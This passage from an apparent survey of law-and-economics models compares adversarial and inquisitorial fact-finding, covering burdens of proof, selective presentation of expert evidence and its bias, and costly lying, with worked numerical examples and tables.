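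A contest therefore produces fewer errors when knowledge is concentrated in one party, even if the average stays the same. If each party has a 0.6 chance of holding proof, the error rate is 0.20. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.3, the error rate falls to 0.05, and if one party always held proof, it would be zero. An investigator whose chance equals the 0.6 average has an error rate of 0.20 however knowledge is divided between the parties.

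This also means that the objector in the example adds nothing to accuracy. With the burden on the maker, the regulator bans the product whether the objector proves the danger or stays silent. Without him, it would still make only five mistakes. The accuracy comes from the maker, who is well informed and has something to lose, and in this simplified example there is no reason to have an opponent as well.

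An opponent becomes useful once evidence can mislead, because there is then something to rebut. Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, has a model with this feature. Each litigant can pay an expert, who may or may not obtain a result, and the result may be wrong. The litigant shows the result if it is favourable and hides it otherwise. Suppose that each expert obtains a result with a chance of 0.6, that a result is right with a chance of 0.8, and that the defendant is in the right with a prior probability of 0.6. The court makes the following errors:

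- If it consults one expert itself, it is wrong 28.0 percent of the time.
- If each litigant consults one expert, it is wrong 26.8 percent of the time.
- If it consults two experts itself, it is wrong 22.0 percent of the time.

The contest beats the single court expert here, even though the parties are equally well informed, because the defendant's expert sometimes counters a misleading result from the plaintiff's. This fits Shin's finding of strict superiority better than the tie in the two-state example does. The advantage is small, however, and disappears at even prior odds. The court does best by consulting both experts itself. Kim proves the general result that a court decides more accurately when it gets the same amount of expert advice directly rather than through the litigants. Relying on litigants can still help, because they will sometimes pay for an expert when the court would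 find one too expensive.

In Kim's model, what the court infers from silence also depends on what it believes the parties did to find evidence. If it believes both consulted experts of the same quality and neither presents a result, its estimate of who is right doesn't change. If it believes only the plaintiff consulted one, his silence counts against him. With the same experts, his silence raises the probability that the defendant is in the right from 50 to about 63 percent.

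### Presumptions that sustain themselves

In the two-state example, presenting evidence costs nothing. Demougin and Fluet show that when it costs something, the decision maker's interpretation of silence can become self-fulfilling, because neither side will pay to present evidence it doesn't need.

Suppose the regulator approves whenever both sides are silent. The maker of a safe product then has no reason to present its proof, so both sides are silent about all 50 safe products and about the 35 dangerous ones whose danger the objector cannot prove. When both sides are silent, the product is therefore more likely than not to be safe, by 50 to 35. Given how everyone else behaves, the regulator is right to approve it, even though this means approving 35 dangerous products for every 100 it reviews. The opposite presumption, rejecting whenever both sides are silent, is just as stable and leads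 to only five mistakes. In their own model, Demougin and Fluet prove that the court can settle on either presumption when both parties are likely enough to be informed.

A regulator that holds the worse presumption cannot correct it by reasoning, because the evidence it sees keeps confirming the presumption. Somebody has to announce a different burden of proof before the parties decide what to present. A statute or a higher court can do this for a whole class of cases. Demougin and Fluet also consider a judge who does it during the hearing, by telling the parties how he will rule if he receives no more evidence. If the announcement binds him, only the better outcome remains. German judges do something similar when they warn a party that it will probably lose unless it produces more convincing evidence. The warning goes into the record, which makes it difficult to retract.

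A judge can therefore use the burden of proof without being a passive referee. For example, a German judge who relies on counsel for evidence and tells them which side is about to lose can get the benefit that Shin attributes to the adversarial procedure.

The cost of presenting evidence may also affect who should bear the burden of proof. Hay and Spier, in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat burden-of-proof rules as a way to minimize litigation costs. In the example, putting the burden on the maker saves the objector from having to present anything. Demougin and Fluet note that a concern for costs tends to favour putting the burden on the party who can supply the evidence more cheaply, who need not be the party more likely to have it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that adding informants can leave the decision maker worse off when disclosing hard evidence is costly, because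 each informant may disclose less when others disclose more.

### An investigator who can open both files

Shin's assumption of equal average information reasonably keeps the comparison fair, but it gives the investigator less information than the two parties have together. In the example, the chance that both parties lack proof is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so an investigator who could read both sides' files would find proof with a chance of 0.93. He would get half of the remaining cases wrong, for an error rate of 0.035, compared with 0.05 for the contest.

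The next table keeps the parties' average at 0.6 and varies how unequal they are. An investigator informed at that average has an error rate of 0.20 in every row. The last column gives the chance an investigator would need of seeing any particular piece of proof in the files to do as well as the contest.

| Chance that each party holds proof | Error rate of the contest | Error rate of an investigator who sees both files | Access needed to match the contest |
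|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 61% |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 75% |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 87% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 96% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

An investigator can miss more than a third of the parties' information and still do as well as a contest between them if they are equally well informed. But if one party knows much more than the other, the investigator needs almost all of the information, and the better-informed party holds most of it and may not want to share it.

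The figure of 0.93 also assumes that the parties learn things independently, but Olney's tumour counts came from the FDA's files of Searle's own experiments. If everything the objector knows is already in the maker's files, an investigator who reads both sides' files has only a 0.9 chance of finding proof and does only as well as the contest.

To get access on this scale, an investigator needs the legal power to demand the files and some way of telling whether they are complete. The pathologists in the aspartame dispute came fairly close, but they could only record that some slides were missing. Arbitration tribunals can order a party to produce evidence and may draw an adverse conclusion if it refuses. They are then inferring from silence again, although they have a better basis for doing so when they know that a particular document exists.

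The law also protects some evidence from disclosure. Kim notes that in American litigation a party generally cannot obtain the opinion of an expert whom its opponent consulted but did not call as a witness. A party can therefore consult a dozen experts and call only the one whose opinion helps it most, and a court that sees only the testimony will not know about the other eleven. An investigator's access to evidence may also depend on the goodwill of the party under investigation, as it can when outsiders evaluate a company's AI system.

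Opening the files may also change what goes into them. The calculation treats the chances of 0.9 and 0.3 as fixed, but a maker that expects an investigator to read every result may run fewer tests or avoid the ones it fears. If opening the files lowered the maker's chance of holding proof from 0.9 to 0.8, the investigator's error rate would rise to 0.07, and the contest with closed files would be better.

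An investigator can also read the files while the parties continue to present their cases. What he should look for depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the maker bears it, the regulator already bans every product that the maker cannot prove safe, so finding proof of danger in the maker's files would not change the decision. The investigator can help only by finding proof of safety that the objector has withheld, which lowers the error rate from 0.05 to 0.035. If the objector bears the burden, the investigator should look for proof of danger in the maker's files, and finding it lowers the error rate from 0.35 to 0.035. Access to a company's files is therefore far more useful to patients who must prove that a marketed drug harmed them than to a regulator that can refuse approval until the company proves the drug safe.

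## How choosing the best evidence on each side biases the result

Shin's arbitrator can correct for hidden evidence because he knows how likely each party is to have evidence. A court without that knowledge may have to take the evidence at face value, even though each side presents only the best evidence it found. Daughety and Reinganum show that the two sides' exaggerations often do not cancel out, even when both sides search the same body of evidence and the court treats their submissions alike. They call the resulting average error in one direction equilibrium bias, because it arises when each party does the best it can against the other.

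### Searching until the evidence is good enough

Suppose a product has injured someone, and the court only has to decide how much the maker must pay. Both parties know the true harm, d, but cannot prove it, so they consult experts. The experts all use sound methods but reach different figures, which average d. Both parties choose from the same large pool, so neither has better experts available. Each consultation costs the plaintiff c_P and the defendant c_D, and nobody else sees how many experts a party has consulted. The plaintiff presents the highest figure he has obtained, the defendant presents its lowest, and the court awards the average of the two.

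Each draw from the pool could also be a laboratory test, or one run of a safety test on an AI system. The legal scholar Jonah Gelbach argues that testing many soil samples and reporting the favourable ones has the same statistical properties as consulting many experts and naming one as a witness. Robertson replies that the two practices are quite different as sources of knowledge. The model does not include any such difference.

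Each party needs a stopping rule, which sets how good its evidence must be before it stops searching and presents it. The party cannot recover what it has already spent, and the next expert's figure does not depend on the earlier ones. It therefore faces the same choice after every disappointing figure, so its best rule is to keep the same threshold throughout the search.

The threshold is easy to derive if the figures are equally likely to fall anywhere between a lowest value L and a highest value H, a range of width Δ. Suppose the plaintiff already has a figure of s. Another expert will beat it with probability (H−s)/Δ, and by (H−s)/2 on average when that happens. The court averages the two sides' figures, so only half of the improvement reaches the award. Another draw is therefore worth (H−s)²/(4Δ) to the plaintiff, and he should stop once this is no more than c_P. The same reasoning applies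 to the defendant, which gives the thresholds

s_P = H − 2√(Δc_P) and s_D = L + 2√(Δc_D).

These hold as long as each draw costs less than Δ/4. The plaintiff's evidence is then equally likely to be anywhere between s_P and H, and the defendant's anywhere between L and s_D. Averaging the midpoints of those two ranges gives the expected award:

d + [√(Δc_D) − √(Δc_P)]/2.

Suppose the true harm is 50, each draw of evidence is equally likely to give any figure between 0 and 100, and the award is the average of the two figures presented. A draw costs the plaintiff 4 and the defendant 1. The plaintiff stops at 60 or above. At exactly 60, another draw has a 40 percent chance of raising the plaintiff's figure by an average of 20. This would raise the award by half as much, so the draw is worth 4, equal to its cost. The defendant stops at 20 or below. At exactly 20, another draw has a 20 percent chance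 of lowering the defendant's figure by an average of 10, so it is worth 1, also equal to its cost. On average, the plaintiff presents 80 and the defendant presents 10, so the expected award is 45, which is 5 below the true harm.

The plaintiff consults 2.5 experts on average and spends 10, while the defendant consults 5 and spends 5. The expected award is 45, which is 5 less than the true harm. When evidence is evenly spread, this shortfall always equals the difference between what the two sides spend on searching. Expensive evidence therefore hurts the plaintiff twice, since he spends more on it and receives a smaller award. After paying for his search, he keeps 35 of the 50 he lost. If each expert cost both sides 4, the plaintiff's threshold would be 60, the defendant's would be 40, and the expected award would be 50.

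### Why the court does not undo the selection

A court could correct for the parties' selection if it knew both parties' costs and the width of the range in the example. Suppose it received figures of 84 from the plaintiff and 12 from the defendant. The plaintiff's figure must lie within 40 of the top of the range, so the true harm is between 34 and 74. The defendant's figure must lie within 20 of the bottom, so the harm is between 42 and 62. If the court had no earlier reason to favour one value over another, its best estimate would be 52, whereas the average of the two figures is 48. The defendant's figure is more informative because the defendant searched harder.

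This is how a Bayesian court would reason, starting from prior beliefs and updating them on the evidence the parties chose to present. Daughety and Reinganum doubt that a real court can do this. The court does not see the evidence that the parties discarded or that the rules exclude. It does not know how many experts each side consulted, how wealthy the parties are or what a search costs them. Even the range of possible figures depends on the true harm, which is what the court is trying to find. The court would have to guess at all of this, and its decision would depend heavily on the guesses.

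They also argue, following Richard Posner, that the parties have less reason to produce evidence if the court relies on strong prior beliefs. A careful manufacturer can probably find favourable evidence more easily than a careless one. If such evidence counts for less, manufacturers have less incentive to be careful.

Legal rules also restrict the inferences a court can draw. For example, it may not infer anything unfavorable from someone's use of the privilege against self-incrimination. In American employment law, a rejected applicant can create a presumption of discrimination by showing that he was qualified and the job went to someone of another race. If the employer offers no evidence, the applicant wins, although these facts alone may not make discrimination very likely. Judges may even decide a case on the clear and uncontradicted testimony of a witness with an interest in the outcome.

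Daughety and Reinganum therefore describe the court by a set of axioms, or conditions that its rule for combining evidence must meet. The axioms apply to the question of whether the defendant is liable at all. Suppose the plaintiff's evidence puts the probability of liability at x and the defendant's evidence puts it at y. The court's own assessment must satisfy four conditions:

- It rises when either x or y rises.
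- It lies between x and y.
- It treats the two submissions symmetrically, in both absolute and proportional terms.
- It does not depend on the order in which the court compares the pieces of evidence.

Daughety and Reinganum (2000), in *Appealing judgments*, show that a single family of continuous formulas meets such conditions:

R(x, y) = [(x^q + y^q)/2]^(1/q), or √(xy) when q = 0.

With x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, the court's assessment is 0.5 if q is 1 and 0.4 if q is 0. A higher q favours the plaintiff, and they interpret it as a broader reading of the law. Swapping the two sides' figures leaves the assessment unchanged for any value of q. They use the simple average for damages, partly to keep the mathematics manageable.

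The value of q also affects how the parties respond to each other. When q is 1, neither side's best threshold depends on what the other does. When q is below 1, a plaintiff who searches harder leads the defendant to search harder too, but a defendant who searches harder discourages the plaintiff. For example, if the court uses √(xy), raising the plaintiff's evidence x from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.054 to the court's assessment when the defendant's evidence y is 0.2, but only 0.027 when the defendant has searched harder and found evidence of 0.05. Daughety and Reinganum consider a q below 1 more plausible and cite data from 369 federal civil suits that fit this case.

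They concede that treating the court as mostly bound by rules, with some room for Bayesian reasoning, is a judgment call. This choice matters because the bias exists only if the court cannot infer from the evidence what search produced it.

### When very high figures are rare but possible

Equal costs removed the bias in the example only because the figures were spread evenly around the true harm. Estimates of damages may be lopsided, since precedent may keep most experts' figures low while an inventive argument about lost future profits occasionally produces a very large one. Daughety and Reinganum represent this with an exponential distribution, in which 63 percent of figures fall below the average and a few lie far above it. The average figure still equals the true harm, so one expert chosen at random would be right on average.

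With this distribution, a plaintiff whose best figure so far is s has probability e^(−s/d) of beating it on the next draw, by an average of d when he succeeds. The award rises by half of that gain, so he stops once his best figure reaches s_P = d·ln(d/2c_P), or after a single draw if each draw costs more than half the harm. The defendant stops once his lowest figure is at or below s_D, where s_D/d + e^(−s_D/d) = 1 + 2c_D/d. Figures cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so only the defendant faces a bound on how favorable his evidence can be.

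The bias therefore favours the plaintiff when searches are cheap and shifts towards the defendant as they become more expensive. If the true harm is 50 and both sides pay the same amount per draw, the expected award is 109 when a draw costs 1, 59 when it costs 10, and 45 when it costs 20. At a cost of 20, the plaintiff draws too few times to have much chance of finding one of the rare large figures.

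The size of the harm also matters, because larger harms usually don't cost proportionally more to investigate. The next table holds the cost of a draw at 10 for both sides and omits the fixed costs of a trial. The last column shows what the plaintiff would keep if each side presented the first figure it obtained.

| True harm | Expected award | Plaintiff's expected search cost | What the plaintiff keeps | What he would keep after one draw each |
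|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.5 | 10 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 58.8 | 25 | 33.8 | 40 |
| 100 | 146.1 | 50 | 96.1 | 90 |
| 200 | 352.5 | 100 | 252.5 | 190 |

People with small injuries get too little compensation and people with large ones get too much. These errors may not balance out across cases. Even if they did, a manufacturer could pay less by shifting from rare, severe accidents to frequent, minor ones. Daughety and Reinganum suggest that companies may direct their research toward this shift.

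### When one side has more at stake

Many trials decide liability before damages. When Polaroid sued Kodak over its instant-photography patents, the liability trial took place in 1985 and the damages trial in 1990. Splitting a trial gives the defendant more at stake in the liability stage than the plaintiff, because a defendant who loses that stage must pay the award plus its own costs in the damages stage, while a plaintiff who wins receives the award minus its costs.

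Suppose that the true harm is 50, that each draw of damages evidence produces a figure spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that a draw costs either side 4. The expected award is then 50, and each side spends 10 on damages evidence, so the plaintiff stands to gain 40 from a finding of liability and the defendant stands to lose 60. The true probability that the defendant caused the harm is 50 percent. Each draw of evidence on this question produces a probability spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent and costs either side 1. The court averages the two submissions and finds the defendant liable with the resulting probability.

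The plaintiff stops once his evidence puts the probability at 68 percent or more, and the defendant stops once his evidence puts it at 26 percent or less. The defendant takes 3.9 draws on average and the plaintiff takes 3.2. The court's average assessment is 48.5 percent. This is only slightly below 50 percent, but the gap grows with the cost of the later stage. If presenting a case on damages also cost each side a fixed 20, the plaintiff would stand to gain only 20 and the defendant would stand to lose 80, and the average assessment would fall to 44 percent. An expected appeal has the same effect on a trial.

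A contest may leave both sides worse off than a single draw each. Without the fixed cost, the plaintiff in this example can expect to gain 16.3 from going to court and the defendant to lose 33. If each side drew only once in each stage, the plaintiff would expect to gain 22 and the defendant to lose 28. A plaintiff with other costs of suing of 20 would bring the case under the one-draw procedure but not under the contest. Such biases therefore affect which cases reach court as well as how courts decide them. How total spending compares across procedures also depends on factors this model leaves out.

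Daughety and Reinganum expect most of these effects to favour the manufacturer in a lawsuit over a defective product. A corporation can probably find evidence at lower cost than a consumer can and has more at stake in the liability stage, and some injured people will never sue. If consumers expect too little compensation, they may buy less, and manufacturers have less reason to make products safer or to be honest about the risks. These results come from worked examples that use convenient distributions, so they don't measure the bias in actual courts.

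### Remedies that need missing information

If the defendant's searches cost less than the plaintiff's, a court that could observe each side's draws could correct the bias by taxing the defendant's searches or subsidizing the plaintiff's. In the original example, a tax of 3 on each of the defendant's draws would raise its cost per draw to 4 and bring the expected award back to 50. But the court cannot see the draws, so the defendant would report too few of them and a subsidized plaintiff would report too many.

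Making the loser pay the winner's costs creates a different problem. Once the court has found the defendant liable, a plaintiff who expects full reimbursement will not limit his spending on damages evidence. If draws were free to him, he would keep drawing until he had a figure close to 100, and the expected award would rise to 55. Both sides would anticipate this and spend even more on the question of liability.

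Other corrections require the court to already know what it is trying to find out. When the evidence is lopsided, the direction of the bias depends on the true harm. Past verdicts do not help much, because they were also based on selected evidence. In the liability example, the state could equalize the stakes by adding 20 to whatever a successful plaintiff receives, but the right amount depends on the true harm and on the parties' private costs.

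A court could instead allow each side to question the other's witnesses about what they left out. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a party that cross-examines its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld something relevant. They find that cross-examination without appropriate safeguards makes decisions worse.

Daughety and Reinganum also mention that the court could gather some evidence itself, as American courts commonly do in child custody disputes and as Judge Pointer did with his panel on breast implants. Sidak (2013), in *Court Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, draws on his experience as the neutral damages expert Posner appointed in a patent case.

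They leave open how the litigants would respond, but the example gives some idea. Suppose the court obtains one figure from a neutral expert, chosen at random from the same pool, and awards the average of all three figures. Each party's evidence now counts for a third of the award instead of half, so both parties search less. The plaintiff stops at 51 and the defendant at 24.5. The expected award rises only from 45 to 45.9. The award also becomes less predictable, because a single neutral figure can fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A neutral panel that consulted many experts would do better than a single neutral witness, if the court gave its view enough weight.

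### Selection without bias

Selective reporting need not bias the result. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes an earlier model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which gathering evidence is like flipping a coin. Heads support the plaintiff, tails support the defendant, and the probability of heads equals the defendant's true share of the fault. The plaintiff reports only heads and the defendant reports only tails. A naive jury that treats the combined reports as one unbiased sample still reaches the right answer.

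To see why in a simplified version, suppose the defendant's true share of the fault is 70 percent, the loss is 100, and each flip costs 1. The jury awards the share of the loss that it estimates from the reported flips. Each side does best to flip 21 times. On average, the plaintiff then reports 14.7 heads and hides 6.3 tails, while the defendant reports 6.3 tails and hides 14.7 heads. The jury therefore sees an average of 14.7 heads among 21 reported flips, which is 70 percent. The hidden flips cancel out because both sides search equally hard.

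If the plaintiff's flips cost 4 instead, he would flip about 6 times and the defendant about 23, and the jury's estimate would fall to 37 percent. As Daughety and Reinganum point out, the absence of bias therefore depends on the parties being evenly matched.

Froeb and Kobayashi also let the jury start out leaning towards one side, as though it had already seen a few coin flips in that side's favour. The favoured side then searches less for evidence, and the leaning no longer affects the verdict. Farmer and Pecorino reply that this depends on how the leaning enters the jury's calculation. If the jury multiplies the weight of one side's evidence instead of adding to it, competition between the two sides no longer removes the leaning and can make it worse.

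Botelho questions the assumption that a party will always report only favourable evidence to a court with a fixed rule. A court that expects one-sided reports may compensate for them, and a party might then gain by revealing something unfavourable. In Botelho's model, the court can appoint an expert, rely on one litigant or both, or go by its prior beliefs. The litigants choose their reports without knowing which evidence the court will use. Their reports therefore depend on what the court might do and on its prior beliefs, and those beliefs affect the result.

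### Two extreme figures or one average

Even an unbiased procedure can be very wrong in individual cases. Kobayashi and Froeb compare a court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side with an inquisitorial court that uses the mean of a neutral sample. They set up the comparison so that neither procedure is biased, and find that neither is always better when judged on cost and how widely its decisions vary.

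The reason is how evidence scatters around the truth. In the first case, the figures range evenly from 0 to 100, as before. In the second, they follow a double exponential distribution, with most figures near the true harm of 50 and rarer ones trailing off symmetrically on both sides. Their average distance from 50 is 20, which makes the overall scatter about the same as in the first case. The next table compares a contest between parties with equal costs to an investigator who takes the same total number of draws and averages them. The typical error is the standard deviation of the decision.

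| How the evidence scatters | Cost of a draw | Total draws | Typical error of the contest | Typical error of the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 100 | 4 | 5 | 8.2 | 12.9 |
| Evenly between 0 and 100 | 1 | 10 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Clustered near 50, with long tails | 4 | 5 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Clustered near 50, with long tails | 1 | 20 | 14.1 | 6.3 |

When the evidence has firm limits, each side finds one of them by searching hard, and the truth lies halfway between the two. An investigator who averages all the evidence gives the uninformative figures in the middle as much weight as the extremes. *Finite Sample Optimality of Extremes and Mid-range*, a statistics paper, examines the related case of a single sample, in which the midpoint between the largest and smallest observations is an efficient estimate of the centre of a uniform distribution.

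When evidence has long tails, there are no limits for the parties to find. If they search harder, they present more extreme figures, but chance still determines how extreme they are. The contest's typical error therefore stays at 14.1 however easy the search becomes, while the investigator's error keeps falling as the sample grows.

*Experts and Trials II*, a post on a Harvard statistics blog, argues that neither side can risk presenting a representative expert, because the evidence would look lopsided if the other side presented an extreme one. It says both would be better off if they could agree not to slant their evidence, because the decision would be less noisy. That is plausible if the parties can tell which experts are representative. If each side presented the first expert it consulted, decisions based on the evenly spread figures would have a typical error of 20.4, far larger than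 under the contest.

A biased procedure can also be more accurate overall than an unbiased one. In the original example, with costs of 4 and 1, the contest awards 5 too little on average and typically misses the true harm by 8.2. An investigator would need 12 or 13 draws to come as close, while the parties take only 7.5 between them. Someone who goes to court once might reasonably prefer the contest. But for a manufacturer that faces hundreds of similar suits, the random errors largely average out while the bias remains. The manufacturer pays about a tenth less than the harm it causes, so it has less incentive to prevent that harm.

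### Competing interpretations of the same evidence

Bias can persist even if nobody hides evidence. Froeb and colleagues consider a trial in which the court and both parties have all the evidence, and the parties compete to explain it. In merger cases, for instance, opposing economists build different models of the same market to predict how the merger will affect prices, and the tribunal has to choose between models it could not have built itself.

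Each party offers a level of damages and a claim about how widely evidence scatters around that level. A more extreme level pays more if the court accepts it, but it usually fits the evidence less well, so it is less likely to win. Botelho cites a similar observation that plaintiffs in actual trials often prefer a conservative estimate the court will probably accept to an inflated one that lacks credibility.

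In the main numerical example, two pieces of evidence put the damages at 20 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The explanation that fits them best puts the damages at 34.9. The court accepts each party's explanation with a probability proportional to how well it fits. In equilibrium, the plaintiff claims 50.7 and wins 43 percent of the time, while the defendant claims 25.3 and wins the rest of the time. The expected award is 36.2, slightly more than the 34.9 that fits the evidence best.

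In this example, the bias favours the plaintiff even though the evidence favours the defendant. Because the evidence lies in the lower half of the scale, the plaintiff has more room to exaggerate upwards than the defendant has to exaggerate downwards. The plaintiff also claims that such evidence varies widely, with a standard deviation of 21 compared with the defendant's 14, which makes his high figure easier to reconcile with the low evidence. Froeb and colleagues call this an "obfuscation strategy", in which a party with unfavourable evidence does best to claim that the evidence is not very informative. The defendant instead presents the same evidence as precise.

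The bias here is only 1.3 points, while the award has a standard deviation of 12.6 because the court sometimes picks one party's claim and sometimes the other's. A court that awarded the weighted average of the two claims would remove this randomness but keep the bias.

The result depends on how well the court can judge the explanations. If it always recognized the better one, both parties would propose 34.9, because any exaggeration would let the opponent win with a slightly more accurate claim. The court would then do as well as a neutral expert who interpreted the evidence correctly. If the court chose between them at random, the parties would claim 0 and 100.

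More evidence also reduces the bias. Froeb and colleagues simulate 250 sets of evidence at each size, up to 100 pieces per set, and find that both parties' claims and the court's decision move towards the true value as the sets grow. Exaggeration becomes less credible when a claim has to fit a hundred known results instead of two. Lowering the cost of searching does not have this effect when the parties can choose what to show. In the lopsided example, where the true harm is 50, cutting the cost of a draw from 10 to 1 led both sides to gather more evidence, but the expected award rose from 59 to 109.

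## When evidence can be falsified, and what the contest costs

So far, the parties could hide evidence or argue about what it meant, but could not fake it. Shin suspected that his case for the adversarial procedure depended on this, and Vaccari shows that it did. In Vaccari's model, both parties know the truth and must report something to the decision maker. They lose nothing by telling the truth, but lying uses up money, effort or reputation, and bigger lies use up more.

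### A contest between two informed liars

Suppose every product has a safety score between −10 and 10, and a regulator should approve it if the score is positive and ban it if negative. The maker and an objector both know the score. Winning adds 100 to either party's payoff, and telling a lie subtracts the square of the lie's size in points. A 10-point lie therefore cancels the gain from winning, and neither party will tell a bigger one.

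The two parties cannot both be honest all the time. Suppose the regulator expected honesty but heard the maker claim a score of 1 and the objector claim −1. It would have to side with one of them. If it sided with the maker, the maker of a product that scored −1 could claim 1 and gain 100 for a lie costing only 4. If it sided with the objector, the objector could likewise claim −1 for a product that scored 1.

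Since the two parties are evenly matched here, the regulator does best to side with whichever makes the more extreme claim. If the maker claims 6 and the objector claims −7, the regulator bans the product. Each party then mixes truth and lies unpredictably. Vaccari's formulas give the following results for positive scores. The results for negative scores are the same, with the parties' roles reversed.

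| True score | Maker tells the truth | Objector tells the truth | Regulator decides wrongly | Average cost of both parties' lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 4% | 36% | 37% | 64 |
| 2 | 16% | 64% | 24% | 36 |
| 3 | 36% | 84% | 12% | 16 |
| 4 | 64% | 96% | 3% | 4 |
| 5 or more | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

When the score is 5 or more, the objector would have to claim less than −5 to beat an honest maker, a lie of more than 10 points. He doesn't try, so both parties tell the truth although they want opposite decisions. In closer cases, the party in the right lies more often than the party in the wrong, and neither can settle on a single claim. If the maker of a product scoring 2 always told the truth, the objector could win by claiming slightly less than −2, at a cost of about 16. The maker exaggerates to make such a lie more expensive. But if it always exaggerated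 as far as was useful, the objector would give up, and the maker could save money by telling the truth.

Because the cost of a lie rises with the square of its size, a party that lies is more likely to tell a big lie than a small one. Vaccari finds that small lies are more likely than big ones when each additional point of exaggeration costs less than the one before.

The model also has equilibria in which the regulator always decides correctly. In one of them, the maker of any safe product claims a score of 10, while the objector always tells the truth. The maker exaggerates only because the regulator would reject the product if both parties gave it a score of, say, 3. It is hard to believe the regulator would do this, since an objector has no reason to join the maker in overstating a product's safety. Vaccari shows that no equilibrium with perfect decisions survives if the regulator assumes,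 whenever it can, that only one party has departed from its usual behaviour.

### How good an investigator has to be

If all scores between −10 and 10 are equally likely, the regulator in the example decides wrongly 10 percent of the time. If it instead sent an investigator to find out whether the score is positive, and tossed a coin when he failed, it would make fewer mistakes than with the contest as long as he succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

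The contest leads to mistakes only when the score is between −5 and 5, however, while an investigator can also miss a very dangerous product. If the harm from a wrong decision is proportional to the score's distance from zero, the investigator has to succeed more than 94 percent of the time to do better than the contest. The parties also spend an average of 16.7 on lies, which has to be compared with the cost of the investigation.

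Vaccari shows that a sufficiently reliable and precise investigation outperforms the contest, whatever the cost of lying. This establishes only that such an investigator could exist, so a regulator choosing between procedures still has to estimate how good its investigator is and how much lying would cost the parties. If lying cost four times as much in the example, the contest's error rate would fall to 5 percent, and the investigator would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to match it.

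Shin's comparison favored the investigator more than Vaccari's does in one way, because Shin assumed that the investigator was as well informed as the parties were on average. In Vaccari's model the parties know everything, so under Shin's assumption the investigator would never make a mistake. Vaccari allows the investigator to know less than the parties, and the inquisitorial procedure can still be better.

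### Lies that waste money without misleading anyone

Emons and Fluet reach a different conclusion about lying because their arbiter sets an amount of damages instead of deciding yes or no. Both parties know the true amount. Testifying has a fixed cost, and lying costs more the further the claim is from the truth. The arbiter knows these costs and can work out how much a party will exaggerate.

Suppose the arbiter initially expects damages of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Testifying costs 2, plus 0.025 times the square of the exaggeration. In the adversarial procedure, each party decides whether to testify. If the true amount is between 98 and 102, neither testifies, because changing the award would gain them less than the fixed cost of 2. The arbiter then awards 100. If the true amount is above 102, only the plaintiff testifies, and if it is below 98, only the defendant does. They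 never both testify, because the arbiter can work out the truth from one party's testimony, so the other's would add cost without changing the award.

The plaintiff exaggerates even though the arbiter is not misled. The arbiter expects exaggeration and marks every claim down, so an honest plaintiff would receive too little. The exaggeration is zero when the true amount is 102 and grows towards 20 as the true amount rises.

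In the alternative procedure, the arbiter decides whether to hear neither party, one or both. Emons and Fluet call this inquisitorial, although the arbiter relies on the parties for evidence instead of investigating. Their comparison is therefore about who controls the testimony. The table shows the results for the example.

| Procedure | Claims if the true amount is 120 | Award | Cost | Claims if the true amount is 101 | Award | Cost |
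|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parties decide whether to testify | Plaintiff 136.4 | 120 | 8.7 | None | 100 | 0 |
| The arbiter hears only the plaintiff | Plaintiff 140 | 120 | 12 | Plaintiff 121 | 101 | 12 |
| The arbiter hears both | Plaintiff 130, defendant 110 | 120 | 9 | Plaintiff 111, defendant 91 | 101 | 9 |
| The arbiter hears nobody | None | 100 | 0 | None | 100 | 0 |

A party that has to testify alone exaggerates by 20. If both have to testify, each exaggerates by only 10, because the arbiter gives each claim half the weight and a party gains half as much by exaggerating. Halving a lie cuts its cost to a quarter, so the two parties together spend 5 on lying, while one party alone spends 10. Hearing both parties doubles the fixed cost, but it is cheaper overall than hearing one if the fixed cost per party is below 5.

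Letting the parties decide costs even less in this example, about 6.8 on average, mainly because at most one of them pays the fixed cost, and neither does when little is at stake. However, this approach leaves some small errors uncorrected. Hearing both parties would be worth the extra cost only if society valued the harm from an error of 20 at more than about 8,500. If it valued that harm at less than about 6.8, the arbiter would do best to hear nobody.

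Emons and Fluet find that the adversarial procedure is better when accuracy matters moderately, and that the arbiter should take control when it matters very little or a great deal. This holds whenever lying costs are fairly low compared with the fixed cost, or the arbiter already has a good idea of the right amount.

The pattern can fail when lies are expensive and the arbiter knows little beforehand. If the fixed cost in the example fell from 2 to 0.25, hearing both parties would cost 5.5, compared with about 5.65 for letting them decide. The arbiter's control would then be better no matter how much accuracy mattered. The saving is tiny here, but it grows with the arbiter's uncertainty. If the arbiter had almost no idea of the damages, a volunteer would usually exaggerate by nearly 20, and the cost of letting the parties decide would approach 10.25.

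An arbiter who could also let the parties decide whether to testify would do at least as well as under either procedure. Emons and Fluet suggest that he could refuse testimony in trivial disputes, summon the parties when accuracy is vital, and leave the decision to them in intermediate cases.

### When the arbiter misjudges the cost of lying

These results depend on the arbiter knowing how much a lie costs. Suppose the plaintiff in the example can lie at half the cost the arbiter assumes. If he testifies alone, he exaggerates by 40 and the arbiter subtracts the expected 20, so the award is 20 too high. If both parties have to testify, he exaggerates by 20. The arbiter subtracts 10 and averages the result with the defendant's corrected figure, so the award is only 5 too high. A second party that knows the truth therefore reduces the error caused by misjudging the first. This advantage does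 not appear when the arbiter corrects every lie perfectly.

The effect of falsification also depends on the type of decision. In Emons and Fluet's model, a slightly bigger claim earns a slightly bigger award, so the arbiter can work backwards from the claim to the truth, and falsification mainly costs money. In Vaccari's model, the regulator can only approve or ban, and a small change in a claim can reverse the decision, so falsification also causes wrong decisions. A contest over product approval is closer to Vaccari's model, while a contest over a fine or a safe dose is closer to Emons and Fluet's.

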